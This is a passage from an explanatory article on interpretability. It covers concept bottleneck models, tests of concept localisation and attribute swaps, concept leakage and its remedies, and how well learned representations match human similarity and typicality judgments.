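These models' poor results may partly reflect the heatmap method rather than the models themselves. In the benchmark's tests on CUB, the standard model scored 0.28 with Grad-CAM and 0.65 with Guided Grad-CAM, so whether most of the evidence falls on the bird depends on the heatmap method.

The ranking of the models by EPG score isn't reliable either. Alshami and colleagues compared rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation between the Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient rankings was 0.54 on PartImageNet, −0.03 on CUB and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. With only six models, these correlations are rough, but they give no reason to choose one model over another for its EPG score.

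Small concepts are also at a disadvantage. Grad-CAM normally uses a network's last grid of activations. For these models, that grid would have 7 × 7 cells, each covering about 2% of the image. A left eye in Pascal-Part covers 0.35% on average. Even if all the evidence came from the one cell containing the eye, the score would be only about 0.17.

The low scores for object parts are harder to dismiss, because they appear with all three methods, and Input × Gradient works pixel by pixel. But all three rely on the model's gradients, so they could share a fault. The EPG results are a good reason for suspicion, but a stronger test would be to change the concept itself and see whether the model's answer changes.

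### Swapping one attribute

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides such a test with synthetic images of CUB birds, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. For this image, a model that detects crown colour should answer yes for "yellow crown" and no for "blue crown".

When asked for an unusual bird, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown, image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures at the same time, one of the blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. These image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. In the early steps, the method averages the two pictures wherever the noise to be removed is similar, which carries the yellow crown over to the blue jay. It then links the pictures less closely so that each can develop its own details.

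For each combination of bird and attribute, the researchers made 500 images, and a vision-language model selected the 50 that showed the new attribute most clearly. People then checked samples of these images, and the researchers dropped attributes that were correct in fewer than 90% of the samples. The final set has 38,400 images of 33 species. Volunteers identified the new attribute correctly 94% of the time.

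The bottleneck models did far worse. In the original study, the best one, a concept embedding model, detected the new attribute in 45.7% of the images. Alshami and colleagues repeated the test with their six models, which detected it in 28% to 34%:

| Model | New attribute detected | Removed attribute still reported |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 39% |
| Stochastic, global version | 31% | 49% |
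| Concept embedding | 33% | 48% |
| Minimal | 33% | 41% |
| Autoregressive | 34% | 50% |
| Stochastic, amortised version | 34% | 48% |

Both papers describe the detection rates as worse than chance (50%). That comparison isn't very informative, because a model that answers no to everything would detect none of the new attributes and correctly reject all the removed ones. One model in the original study came close to this, with 0.4% and 100%. Comparing the two columns is more informative. All six models reported the removed attribute more often than the new one.

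Bader and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the most similar species and repeat its list of concepts. For the blue jay with the yellow crown, a standard model gave exactly the list for an ordinary blue jay. But the results in the table don't fit a model that always repeats the original species' list, since it would never detect the new attribute. The changed attribute may sometimes make the bird resemble another species, or the model may partly respond to the attribute itself.

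CUB's species-level labels may contribute to the problem because they reward this kind of recall, but replacing them with labels for each image wasn't enough to fix it. When Bader and colleagues trained standard models on the crowdworkers' image labels, detection fell from 41% to 33% for independent training and from 34% to 27% for joint training. Noise in the image labels may explain the drop.

Another possible cause is that the images are synthetic. To limit this effect, the researchers used only species for which a separate classifier recognised every generated picture. Large vision-language models such as CLIP, which have learned from far more varied images, also struggled. The best of them chose the right attribute from a group 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. These models chose the removed attribute two to three times as often as guessing would.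 The pictures' artificial look therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause, though it may lower the scores somewhat.

The two studies got different results for concept embedding models. The model still marked the removed attribute as present in 13% of images in the original study and 48% in the repeat, so training details seem to matter a great deal.

### Building the evidence into the model

These tests can detect misalignment in a finished model, but they don't tell a reader what a concept has come to mean. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, propose a bottleneck model that defines each concept with pictures:

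1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair, skin, lips and nose of a face.
2. The model compares each part with a set of learned prototypes and works out which it resembles most.
3. The part takes its concepts from the matching prototypes. If it matches a picture of blond, wavy hair, the model answers yes for "blond hair" and "wavy hair".
4. A classifier predicts the label from these yes-or-no concepts.

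A reader can inspect the whole list of prototypes and their concepts, called a concept alignment table. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", "red" in this model means "looks like the first picture or the second". Halfway through training, each prototype becomes a real image part from the training data, which keeps the pictures recognisable. The model also recalculates each prototype's internal representation from its picture, so the prototype can't hold information that the picture lacks.

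The cost in accuracy was small:

| Dataset | Concepts, standard model | Concepts, prototype model | Labels, standard model | Labels, prototype model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of coloured digits | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| CelebA faces | 81.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| CUB birds | 89.9% | 90.0% | 63.6% | 63.4% |

To test whether people could repair a misaligned model, Colamonaco and colleagues mislabeled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Some prototypes then paired a picture of one digit with the name of another. These mismatches are easy to spot in the table, which a standard bottleneck model doesn't have. Removing the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on clean test data from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their concepts raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

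Prototypes are examples, though, so they have a weaker form of the shiny-tube problem. A picture of blond, wavy hair doesn't show whether the match depends on the colour or the waves. Several prototypes together narrow this down. For instance, the prototypes for "brown hair" include different hairstyles, which suggests that style doesn't matter. But a neural network still computes the similarity, and images it scores as similar may not look similar to a person.

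Checking the table is also a lot of work. The digits needed 30 prototypes, the faces 120 and the birds 350, and using fewer lowers accuracy.

The method helps least on CUB, where it is most needed. The researchers skipped the segmentation there and treated each photograph as a single part. Each prototype is therefore a whole bird with a list of concepts, and it doesn't show which region led the model to predict "black wings". With 350 prototypes for 200 species, many could stand for a species. The model might then match a blue jay with a yellow crown to an ordinary blue jay and predict a blue crown, so the SUB images would be a good test for this model too.

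## Can a concept carry hidden information to the prediction?

A model can recognise a concept correctly and still use the concept's score to carry other information. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two equally common species of bird, both with striped chests. It gives "striped chest" a score of 0.9 for every bird of the first species and 0.8 for every bird of the second. The presence of stripes doesn't help to distinguish the species, but the classifier can identify every bird correctly by treating any score above 0.85 as a sign of the first species. A reader of the explanation would see only that the model found stripes on every bird.

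This is leakage in its simplest form. In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues measure it with concept-to-label leakage (CTL), a score that Parisini and colleagues proposed in 2025:

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y) / H(y) − I(c; y) / H(y))

Here ĉ is the model's value for a concept, c is the concept's true label, and y is the class. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class in bits, and I(ĉ; y) is how much of that uncertainty knowing ĉ removes. With two equally likely species, H(y) is 1 bit. The species can be identified from the score, so I(ĉ; y) is also 1 bit. The true label is yes for both species, so I(c; y) is 0. The CTL is therefore 1/1 − 0/1 = 1, the highest possible. If the model rounded its scores, both would become yes and the CTL would fall to 0.

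### How researchers found leakage

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a model that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the data contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every image, so a classifier given their true values could only guess. A classifier given the model's concept probabilities instead was right 69% of the time.

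The probabilities help because they vary even when the answer is no. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a higher probability than one that looks nothing like it, so the two numbers roughly describe the digit's shape. The model had learned the concepts before the researchers trained the classifier for odd and even, so a continuous score carries extra information even when nothing has rewarded the model for hiding it.

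Joint training adds a reward for leakage, because the concept values can then adapt to the label. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the knee X-rays by training models with only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. The table shows the typical error in the arthritis grade:

| Source of the concept values | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
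|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, one concept predicted the grade almost as well as ten did, and much better than that concept's true value did. The model's learned value for the concept must have carried a good deal of information about the grade beyond what the true value provides.

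Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended. They describe the sequential models as similar to the true values, but the sequential models had a lower error for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the tenth. This fits the finding of Mahinpei and colleagues that sequential training also leaks information, though less.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was "yes" if at least two of three random numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. When exactly one of those two is positive, the label depends on the third, so a prediction based on the two concepts alone can be right at most 75% of the time. The jointly trained model was right more than 90% of the time.

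Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, also name an insufficient set of concepts as a cause of leakage. They add that training the classifier on concept probabilities improves its label predictions but makes the concepts less accurate and harder to correct.

### Forty concepts for 158 classes

PartImageNet shows how large the effect can be on real photographs. Its 40 yes-or-no concepts could in principle distinguish far more than 158 classes, but many of the classes share the same parts. These are the results from CBM-Bench:

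| Model | Concepts correct | Classes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier given the true concept labels | – | about 12% |
| Three models with hard concepts | 98% | 9–10% |
| Standard model, soft concepts | 99% | 71% |
| Minimal model, soft concepts | 98% | 72% |
| Concept embedding model, soft concepts | 98% | 75% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | – | 77% |

The soft models were 59 to 63 percentage points more accurate than the classifier that used the true concept labels. That classifier's 12% accuracy is not a proven limit, but the hard models also scored close to it. A soft model's explanations might list the same parts, all correct, for two dogs that it labels as different breeds. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because it was almost perfect for every model in the table.

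The soft models had higher CTL scores than the hard ones, but Alshami and colleagues had reason to expect stronger leakage. They suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limits how much extra information the values can hold. This explanation is unconvincing because scores of 0.9 and 0.8 both count as a correct yes, yet the difference between them was enough to identify the striped birds.

A more likely explanation is that CTL is computed for one concept at a time and then averaged. If the 158 classes are equally common, identifying one takes about 7.3 bits. Suppose each of the 40 concepts leaks 0.18 bits, with no overlap. Together they would leak enough to identify the class, but the average CTL would be only 0.18 / 7.3 ≈ 0.025.

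CTL can also miss a leak completely. Suppose both striped species also have long tails, and the model gives "striped chest" and "long tail" scores of either 0.9 or 0.8. The two scores are always equal for the first species and always different for the second. If 0.9 and 0.8 are equally common for each concept in both species, neither score alone reveals which species it is, so both concepts have a CTL of 0, even though comparing the two scores identifies the species every time.

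Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by measuring all the concepts together:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The first term is the uncertainty about the class that remains when we know all the true concepts. The second is what remains when we also know the model's values. In the example with tails, the first is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the leakage is 1 bit.

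To estimate the two terms, the researchers trained one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true concepts and the model's values. They tested this mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage, and the estimates generally fell when the leakage did. However, the results depended on the type of classifier, and a few estimates were negative, which is impossible for an amount of information. For a dataset like PartImageNet, this is the right quantity to estimate, but the estimates would need checking against the plain gap in accuracy.

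*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a simpler test that shuffles the concepts so that they lose their meaning. A model that relies on that meaning should then be no more accurate than chance, which is 10% for ten classes. The label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues showed strong leakage on this test and a second one, because its classifier could infer the class from the continuous concept values.

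### What leakage does to interventions

Suppose a birdwatcher confirms that one of the striped birds has a striped chest. The value for "striped chest" changes to 1, which is above 0.85, so the classifier answers "first species". If the birdwatcher does this for every bird, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although both the model and the birdwatcher had the concept right. Setting every value to 1 erases the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, which was the only information the classifier used.

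This is probably why some models in earlier experiments, such as the X-ray model trained with very little weight on the concepts, got worse after corrections.

CBM-Bench calculates an "intervention risk" score by adding up leakage, poor localisation and low purity, without performing any interventions. The hard models are safer by this score, but if CTL understates leakage, so does the risk score. Correcting concepts and measuring the change in accuracy is a more direct test.

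### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Such a hard concept can carry extra information only by disagreeing with its true label, and a check of concept accuracy can reveal that. How much prediction accuracy this loses depends on the list of concepts. Hard concepts lost almost no accuracy on CUB, where the processed concept labels identify the species, but more than 60 points on PartImageNet.

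But hard concepts don't guarantee a meaningful explanation. Mahinpei and colleagues also defined concepts by cutting the space of digit images at random. With 100 of these meaningless concepts, a classifier told odd digits from even ones 78% of the time using yes-or-no values and 92% using soft ones. The 78% isn't leakage by the CTL formula, since the true labels of the random concepts contain the same information. As with random words, concepts can predict a label without being relevant to it.

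Another remedy is a side channel, which sends extra, unlabelled values to the classifier alongside the concepts. It is meant to carry the missing information so that the concepts don't. In the experiment with three numbers, Mahinpei and colleagues added one unlabelled value for the missing concept. That value didn't reliably learn the concept, and the two labelled concepts still carried information about it. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) also say that side channels improve performance but introduce leakage.

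Havasi and colleagues proposed a side channel too, and a model that predicts hard concepts one after another, so each prediction can use the earlier ones. This model can represent how concepts occur together without passing on soft scores. It is one of the three hard models in CBM-Bench, and it reached only 9% on PartImageNet, because predicting concepts better can't supply missing ones.

Some methods instead try to remove extra information from the soft values during training. Making the concepts uncorrelated isn't enough, because two values can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) introduces the "minimal" model, which tries to make each concept's internal value predictable from the concept's label alone. The striped birds all have the same label, so they should get about the same value. But the minimal model reached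 72% on PartImageNet, so its values carried a lot of extra information, at least with the benchmark's settings.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, train the model to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β × I(X; C)

where X is the image, Z is the network's internal representation, C is the concept values and Y is the label. The first two terms reward concept values that reflect the representation and predict the label. The last term penalises everything the values reveal about the image, and β sets the size of the penalty.

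Galliamov and colleagues report less leakage and better interventions, with little loss of accuracy. For a standard soft model, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% on CUB and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY, a collection of everyday objects. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, accuracy changed by −1.3 to +0.3 points across all the models.

These results don't show that the method would stop a leak like the one on PartImageNet. On CUB, a model can lose all its hidden information and still be accurate. The objective's second term even rewards leaks, because it rewards any information about the label, hidden or not. Giving the two striped species different scores adds 1 bit to the second term and 1 bit to I(X; C), so if β is below 1, these two terms together favour the leak. PartImageNet would be a much better test, because a soft model that still gets 70% of the classes right there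 is still leaking.

### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept that a task will need, so most real lists are incomplete. With an incomplete list, a model without leakage is bound to be inaccurate, and few people will use it.

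The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: apart from the concepts, the model's values contain all the other information in the image that helps to predict the label.
- Localisation: the information about each concept is in the part of the values that an intervention changes.

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for predicting the wrong label when every concept has its true value. This encourages the model to use corrected concepts well and to keep any other useful information where a correction won't erase it.

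The main experiment used CUB with only 22 concepts. A model with a side channel of 500 unlabelled values, trained with this penalty, identified 73.3% of the birds correctly. An independently trained model without the side channel identified 47.6%. Both models detected concepts about equally well, and the one with the side channel benefited more from corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, while two training runs of the model without a side channel shared 4.5. Without the penalty, the average fell to 2.0. By the usual standards, the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as the clean one, so critics who call it less interpretable need to explain what they mean.

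The paper doesn't claim that all leakage is harmless. Without the penalty, some leaky models hardly improved when someone corrected their concepts. The paper also accepts that leakage may help a model use shortcuts, such as a misleading background, but doesn't address this because it considers it a problem of neural networks in general.

### How well does the defence hold up?

The practical part of the argument is strong, because a model that is right 73% of the time and accepts corrections is more useful for most purposes than one that is right 48% of the time. But the promise about corrections needs a qualification. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a later paper that Espinosa Zarlenga helped to write, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out that the penalty only covers the case where someone corrects every concept, while in practice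 people correct a few.

A partial correction can give the classifier a combination that did not occur in its training. Suppose the side channel registers the shadow on the finch's head. During training, the classifier may learn that "no red crown" together with a shadow often means "finch", because the model misses crowns in shadow. If a birdwatcher changes "red crown" to yes, the side channel still registers the shadow, so the classifier receives "red crown" together with a shadow.

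Verghese and colleagues prove that such harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds. This weakens the original paper less than it seems to, since Espinosa Zarlenga had already said that the two conditions don't guarantee useful interventions, because an intervention's usefulness also depends on the classifier.

They trained models with side channels on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts one by one, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss (a measure of error). But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than it had been before any corrections.

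The 91.2% overstates the harm because it includes orders in which the loss rose only slightly. The largest increase during the corrections averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the 0.0198 increase after all 50 corrections in a model trained without the penalty. Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that raises the loss, cut the largest increase to 0.0004 and the share of affected orders to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Training with these penalties can therefore make leaky models fairly safe to correct, though not completely safe. The harm was greater when the concepts left out more of the information needed for the task.

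The paper's argument about explanations is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga writes that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But if a model's classifier receives only yes-or-no concepts, those concepts fully determine its prediction. They may not be enough to identify the right species, but they account for the model's answer, even when it is wrong. If the classifier also receives a side channel of 500 unlabelled values, the concepts give only part of the reason for each answer.

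Comparing the weights doesn't settle this either. The five largest weights may belong to the same concepts in both models, but hundreds of smaller weights can have a large combined effect, especially if the unlabelled values are large. The two models' accuracy differs by 26 points, so the side channel must matter a great deal.

Someone auditing a model for shortcuts has good reason to insist on purity, because the background could influence the prediction through the unnamed part. For a tool that people use to get accurate predictions, a side channel seems acceptable if the tool's makers report the model's accuracy with and without it. Users would then know that the concepts alone support, say, 48% accuracy and that the rest comes from the side channel.

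When soft concepts predict the label much better than hard ones, Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that experts should look for new concepts or split the existing ones into more useful parts. For the dogs in PartImageNet, experts might replace "quadruped head" with concepts for ear shape and muzzle length.

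## How well do learned representations match the structure of human concepts?

A reader who sees "dog" in an explanation already knows that dogs are more like wolves than like trout, that a Labrador is a more typical dog than a hairless Chihuahua, and that every dog is an animal. If a model groups things differently, the reader may draw the wrong conclusions from the explanation, even if the model detects dogs accurately. Researchers therefore also compare how concepts relate to each other in models and in people.

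### Similarity, typicality and the basic level

Similarity is how alike two things seem. Typicality is how good an example something is of its category. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch collected much of the classic evidence on typicality in the 1970s. She argued that categories centre on prototypes rather than a list of features that every member shares.

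Concepts also come in levels, from "animal" to "dog" to "poodle". People usually choose the word from the middle level, which Rosch and her colleagues called the basic level. "Animal" is a superordinate category and "poodle" is a subordinate one. The basic level varies between people, so a birdwatcher may say "finch" where others say "bird".

### How researchers measure the match

In one common test, people see images of three objects and pick the odd one out. For a network, researchers take its activations for the three images, find the most similar pair, and count the remaining image as its choice. Guessing would match a person's answer a third of the time. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) favors this task over rating scales because it doesn't require people to use a scale in the same way or put a number on how similar two things seem.

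Most of the studies below use THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 everyday objects, with 4.7 million answers from people asked to pick the odd one out of three objects. People agree with one another on about two-thirds of these triplets, so 60% is close to the highest score we could expect from a model.

The other common test is representational similarity analysis (RSA). Researchers list the similarity of every pair of objects, once for people and once for the network, and correlate the two lists. Here is an invented example with four images:

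| Pair | Similarity for people (0–10) | Similarity in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Fern, cactus | 8 | 0.8 |
| Lizard, dog | 7 | 0.4 |
| Lizard, cactus | 3 | 0.6 |
| Lizard, fern | 2 | 0.7 |
| Dog, fern | 1 | 0.2 |
| Dog, cactus | 0 | 0.1 |

The usual choice is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order. The two lists rank four of the six pairs identically and swap "lizard, dog" (2nd for people, 4th for the network) with "lizard, fern" (4th and 2nd). The differences in rank are 2 and 2, so the correlation is

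1 − 6 × (2² + 2²) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.77

A single high correlation can hide a systematic error. Here, the network groups the lizard with the plants. From the lizard, the dog and the fern, people would pick the fern as the odd one out, but the network would pick the dog. It makes the same mistake when the cactus replaces the fern, so it matches people on only two of the four possible triplets.

### Vision models at three levels

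Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* that a standard image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. They suspected that vision models capture close relations, such as those between dog breeds, much better than distant ones, such as dogs and fish both being animals.

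To test this, they collected a new set of odd-one-out answers, called Levels, from 473 people. Coarse triplets showed three images from different categories, fine triplets showed three from the same category, and boundary triplets showed two from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet.

The team then tried to correct the models in three steps:

1. They took SigLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and learned a linear transformation of its image vectors that made its choices more like the human answers in THINGS. Its accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
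2. This "teacher" sorted the images of ImageNet into 500 clusters. The team drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how probable the teacher found each possible answer.
3. They trained other vision models to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

Passing on probabilities lets the other models learn which triplets are hard as well as which answer is right. These are the accuracies on Levels:

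| Triplets | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before training, several models were already excellent on the coarse triplets, which require spotting the image from a different category, but the worst model was barely better than guessing. Training improved scores most on these triplets. On the fine triplets, the best model, DINOv1, scored 62.9% both before and after training.

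The team compared each model with the majority answer. A model that captures the average opinion can match the majority more often than one person does, so scores above human agreement don't mean that the models are more humanlike than people are.

The trained models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. On coarse triplets, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5. The models also improved at ordinary tasks. When they learned new categories from one labelled image per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons.

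Neither language training nor better-chosen categories were enough by themselves to make models match human similarity judgments. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and images, did about as well on Levels as the better vision models had before the extra training, or slightly better. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2021) presented ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images from 565 basic-level categories chosen to reflect what matters to people, and reported that training on it produced better models of human vision. Muttenthaler and colleagues nevertheless found that networks trained on ecoset had severe difficulty matching similarity judgments. Both results can be right, because a network may process images somewhat as people do without learning to group a lizard with a dog.

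This training seems useful for building a new model whose concepts people will have to understand, but it can't help explain an existing one. If a deployed classifier confuses lizards with ferns and a retrained copy doesn't, studying the copy will mislead people about the original.

### The same choice for different reasons

An accuracy or a correlation shows how closely a model matches people, but not where the two differ. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) looked for the properties that explain the choices. It used the human answers from THINGS and 20 million simulated answers from VGG-16, an older image classifier that researchers often compare with human vision. For each set of answers, an algorithm described every object by its scores on a small number of dimensions, and adjusted the scores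 until they predicted the choices. The scores couldn't be negative, and most had to be zero, which tends to produce dimensions that people can name.

The method found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two experts who didn't know each dimension's source rated it as mainly semantic (such as "food"), mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions dominated for people, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same bias. The bias was weaker but still present in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

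The overall correlation between people and VGG-16 in representational similarity analysis (RSA) was 0.55. Noise in the human data can't explain much of the gap, because the human dimensions captured 91% of the explainable variance. When each human dimension was paired with the most similar one in the network, the correlations declined gradually from a maximum of 0.80.

Even the well-matched pairs differed. The network had a dimension that looked like "animal", but some animals scored very low on it, while cages, mesh and some natural objects scored high. Someone reading an explanation that used the label "animal" would assume it covered animals and excluded cages. A "string" dimension also included things that weren't string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

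Standard checks didn't reveal these problems. Heatmaps highlighted sensible parts of the images, and pictures generated to score as high as possible on a dimension fitted its name. The mismatch appeared only when the team looked for images on which people and the network disagreed. Checking a concept by its strongest examples, as many naming methods do, is therefore a weak test. Errors are more likely to be among images a person wouldn't expect.

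The team also removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. People and the network often chose the same image because of different dimensions. For instance, given a lime, a lettuce and a brick, both might pick the brick as the odd one out, the person because the other two are food and the network because they are green. This would count as perfect agreement if only the choices were scored.

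### Object concepts in language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the odd-one-out task to ChatGPT-3.5, using written descriptions of the THINGS objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using the images. From 4.7 million answers, the team derived 66 dimensions for each model. Most were easy to interpret, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in human judgments. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern" as examples of the dimensions. According to Xinhua (2025), models that handle images as well as text matched human choices better than text-only models did.

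Du and colleagues also found that the dimensions matched activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places. They describe the models' representations as similar but not identical to human ones.

These results are based on the models' answers. A chatbot is trained on a great deal of text in which people compare things, so it may answer as a person would even if its internal concepts have a different structure. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) instead compared people's typicality ratings with the embeddings (internal vectors) of more than 40 language models. They digitised the ratings from three classic psychology datasets, two of them by Rosch, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

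The researchers first tested whether the models' vectors fall into the same categories as people's. They grouped the vectors with k-means, using as many clusters as there were human categories, and measured the overlap with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings. At each model's best layer, the scores averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

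The results for typicality were much weaker. If a model represents robins as more typical birds than penguins, the vector for "robin" should be closer than the vector for "penguin" to the vector for "bird". The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text, such as Llama and Qwen. The layers that separated the categories best did worse on typicality than the input layer.

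#### Do language models compress more than people?

Shani and colleagues also scored each set of categories by

complexity + β × spread

Complexity is measured in bits, as in Zaslavsky and colleagues' study of colour words, and rises as the categories become finer. Spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. Lower scores are better, and the team set β to 1.

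The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that are more useful for flexible reasoning.

The conclusion may be true, but this comparison is poor evidence for it. The spread is measured between embeddings, and k-means is designed to minimize it. Human categories weren't designed around a model's distances, so they were likely to score worse. The score also adds bits to squared distances, so doubling the length of every vector would change the balance between the two terms without changing any category. The typicality result doesn't have this problem and deserves more weight.

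### Why the findings seem to clash

Taken together, these studies look contradictory. Muttenthaler and colleagues find that vision models are worst at broad relations, while Shani and colleagues find that language models get broad categories right and miss the finer structure. Much of the conflict disappears once we look at what each test asks:

| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levels, boundary | Do two images of the same kind go together? | 70–94% correct |
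| Levels, coarse | Which kinds of thing are closer to each other? | 36–57% correct |
| Clustering of words | Do items of the same kind go together? | Overlap of about 0.55 |
| Typicality of words | How close is an item to the name of its category? | Correlation mostly below 0.15 |

Both groups found that models are reasonably good at grouping things of the same kind. The clustering test doesn't check whether "bird" is closer to "fish" than to "furniture", so it can't detect the weakness that Muttenthaler and colleagues found. The models also learned from different data. Text often says that lizards are animals, whereas a photograph of a lizard may mostly show leaves.

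The weak typicality result is probably partly due to the measure, which works only if a model stores typicality as the distance between two word vectors. Generating text doesn't particularly require "robin" to be near "bird". *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations that language models formed while inferring a concept from context, and these predicted human judgments well. Applying both methods to the same models and the same 1,049 items would show how much the measure matters.

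The measure can't be the whole explanation, however. BERT and Llama got very different scores on the same typicality test, which suggests that the type of model matters too. Models also seem less consistent than people when the task changes. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated the relations among 30 items from different tasks, such as listing an item's features and choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. The estimates were consistent across tasks for people but not for the models. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found a similar pattern between words and pictures. People's ratings of object names had a correlation of 0.73 with distances based on other people's judgments of images. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings of names and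 its ratings of images was only 0.48 for one set of images and 0.53 for another.

Those models are several generations old, but embedding models in a recent benchmark, *Aligned Machine* (2026), also matched human judgments less well on text than on images. The models agreed with people on 59% to 64% of comparisons between images and 52% to 56% of comparisons between an image and a text. Agreement was lowest for comparisons between texts, falling below 50% for some models. With only 100 comparisons for images and 100 for texts, each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too large to rank the models. Every model agreed with people most on images and least on texts, but all were tested on the same items, so the choice of items could partly explain this pattern.

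Even for concrete objects, the gap between models and people depends on the kind of property. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text fell short on properties that people know through their senses and movements. This matters for explanations that use words such as "rough" or "heavy", because a text-only model has learned them without sensory experience.

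#### Which layer, and which network?

How closely a model matches people also depends on which layer researchers examine. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that convolutional networks matched people best in their final layer, while transformers trained on images and text did so in their middle layers. A study that examines only the last layer could therefore underestimate how well a transformer matches people.

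Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can also learn different representations. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* trained such networks and found that they were about equally accurate, but their similarity matrices diverged in the deeper layers. But *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with varied designs and found some that appear across all kinds of network. These shared dimensions would be a sensible place to look for concepts, because an explanation based on them is less likely to depend on an accident of training.

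### Are a network's concepts convex?

Gärdenfors's original criterion for natural concepts was convexity, meaning that anything between two members of a category should also belong to it. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch et al., 2023) tested whether this holds inside neural networks.

They measured convexity in two ways. For Euclidean convexity, they took the activations of two images that the network gave the same label, such as "bird", and chose ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between them. They fed each point through the rest of the network and counted how many were still labelled "bird". If eight were, the pair scored 0.8.

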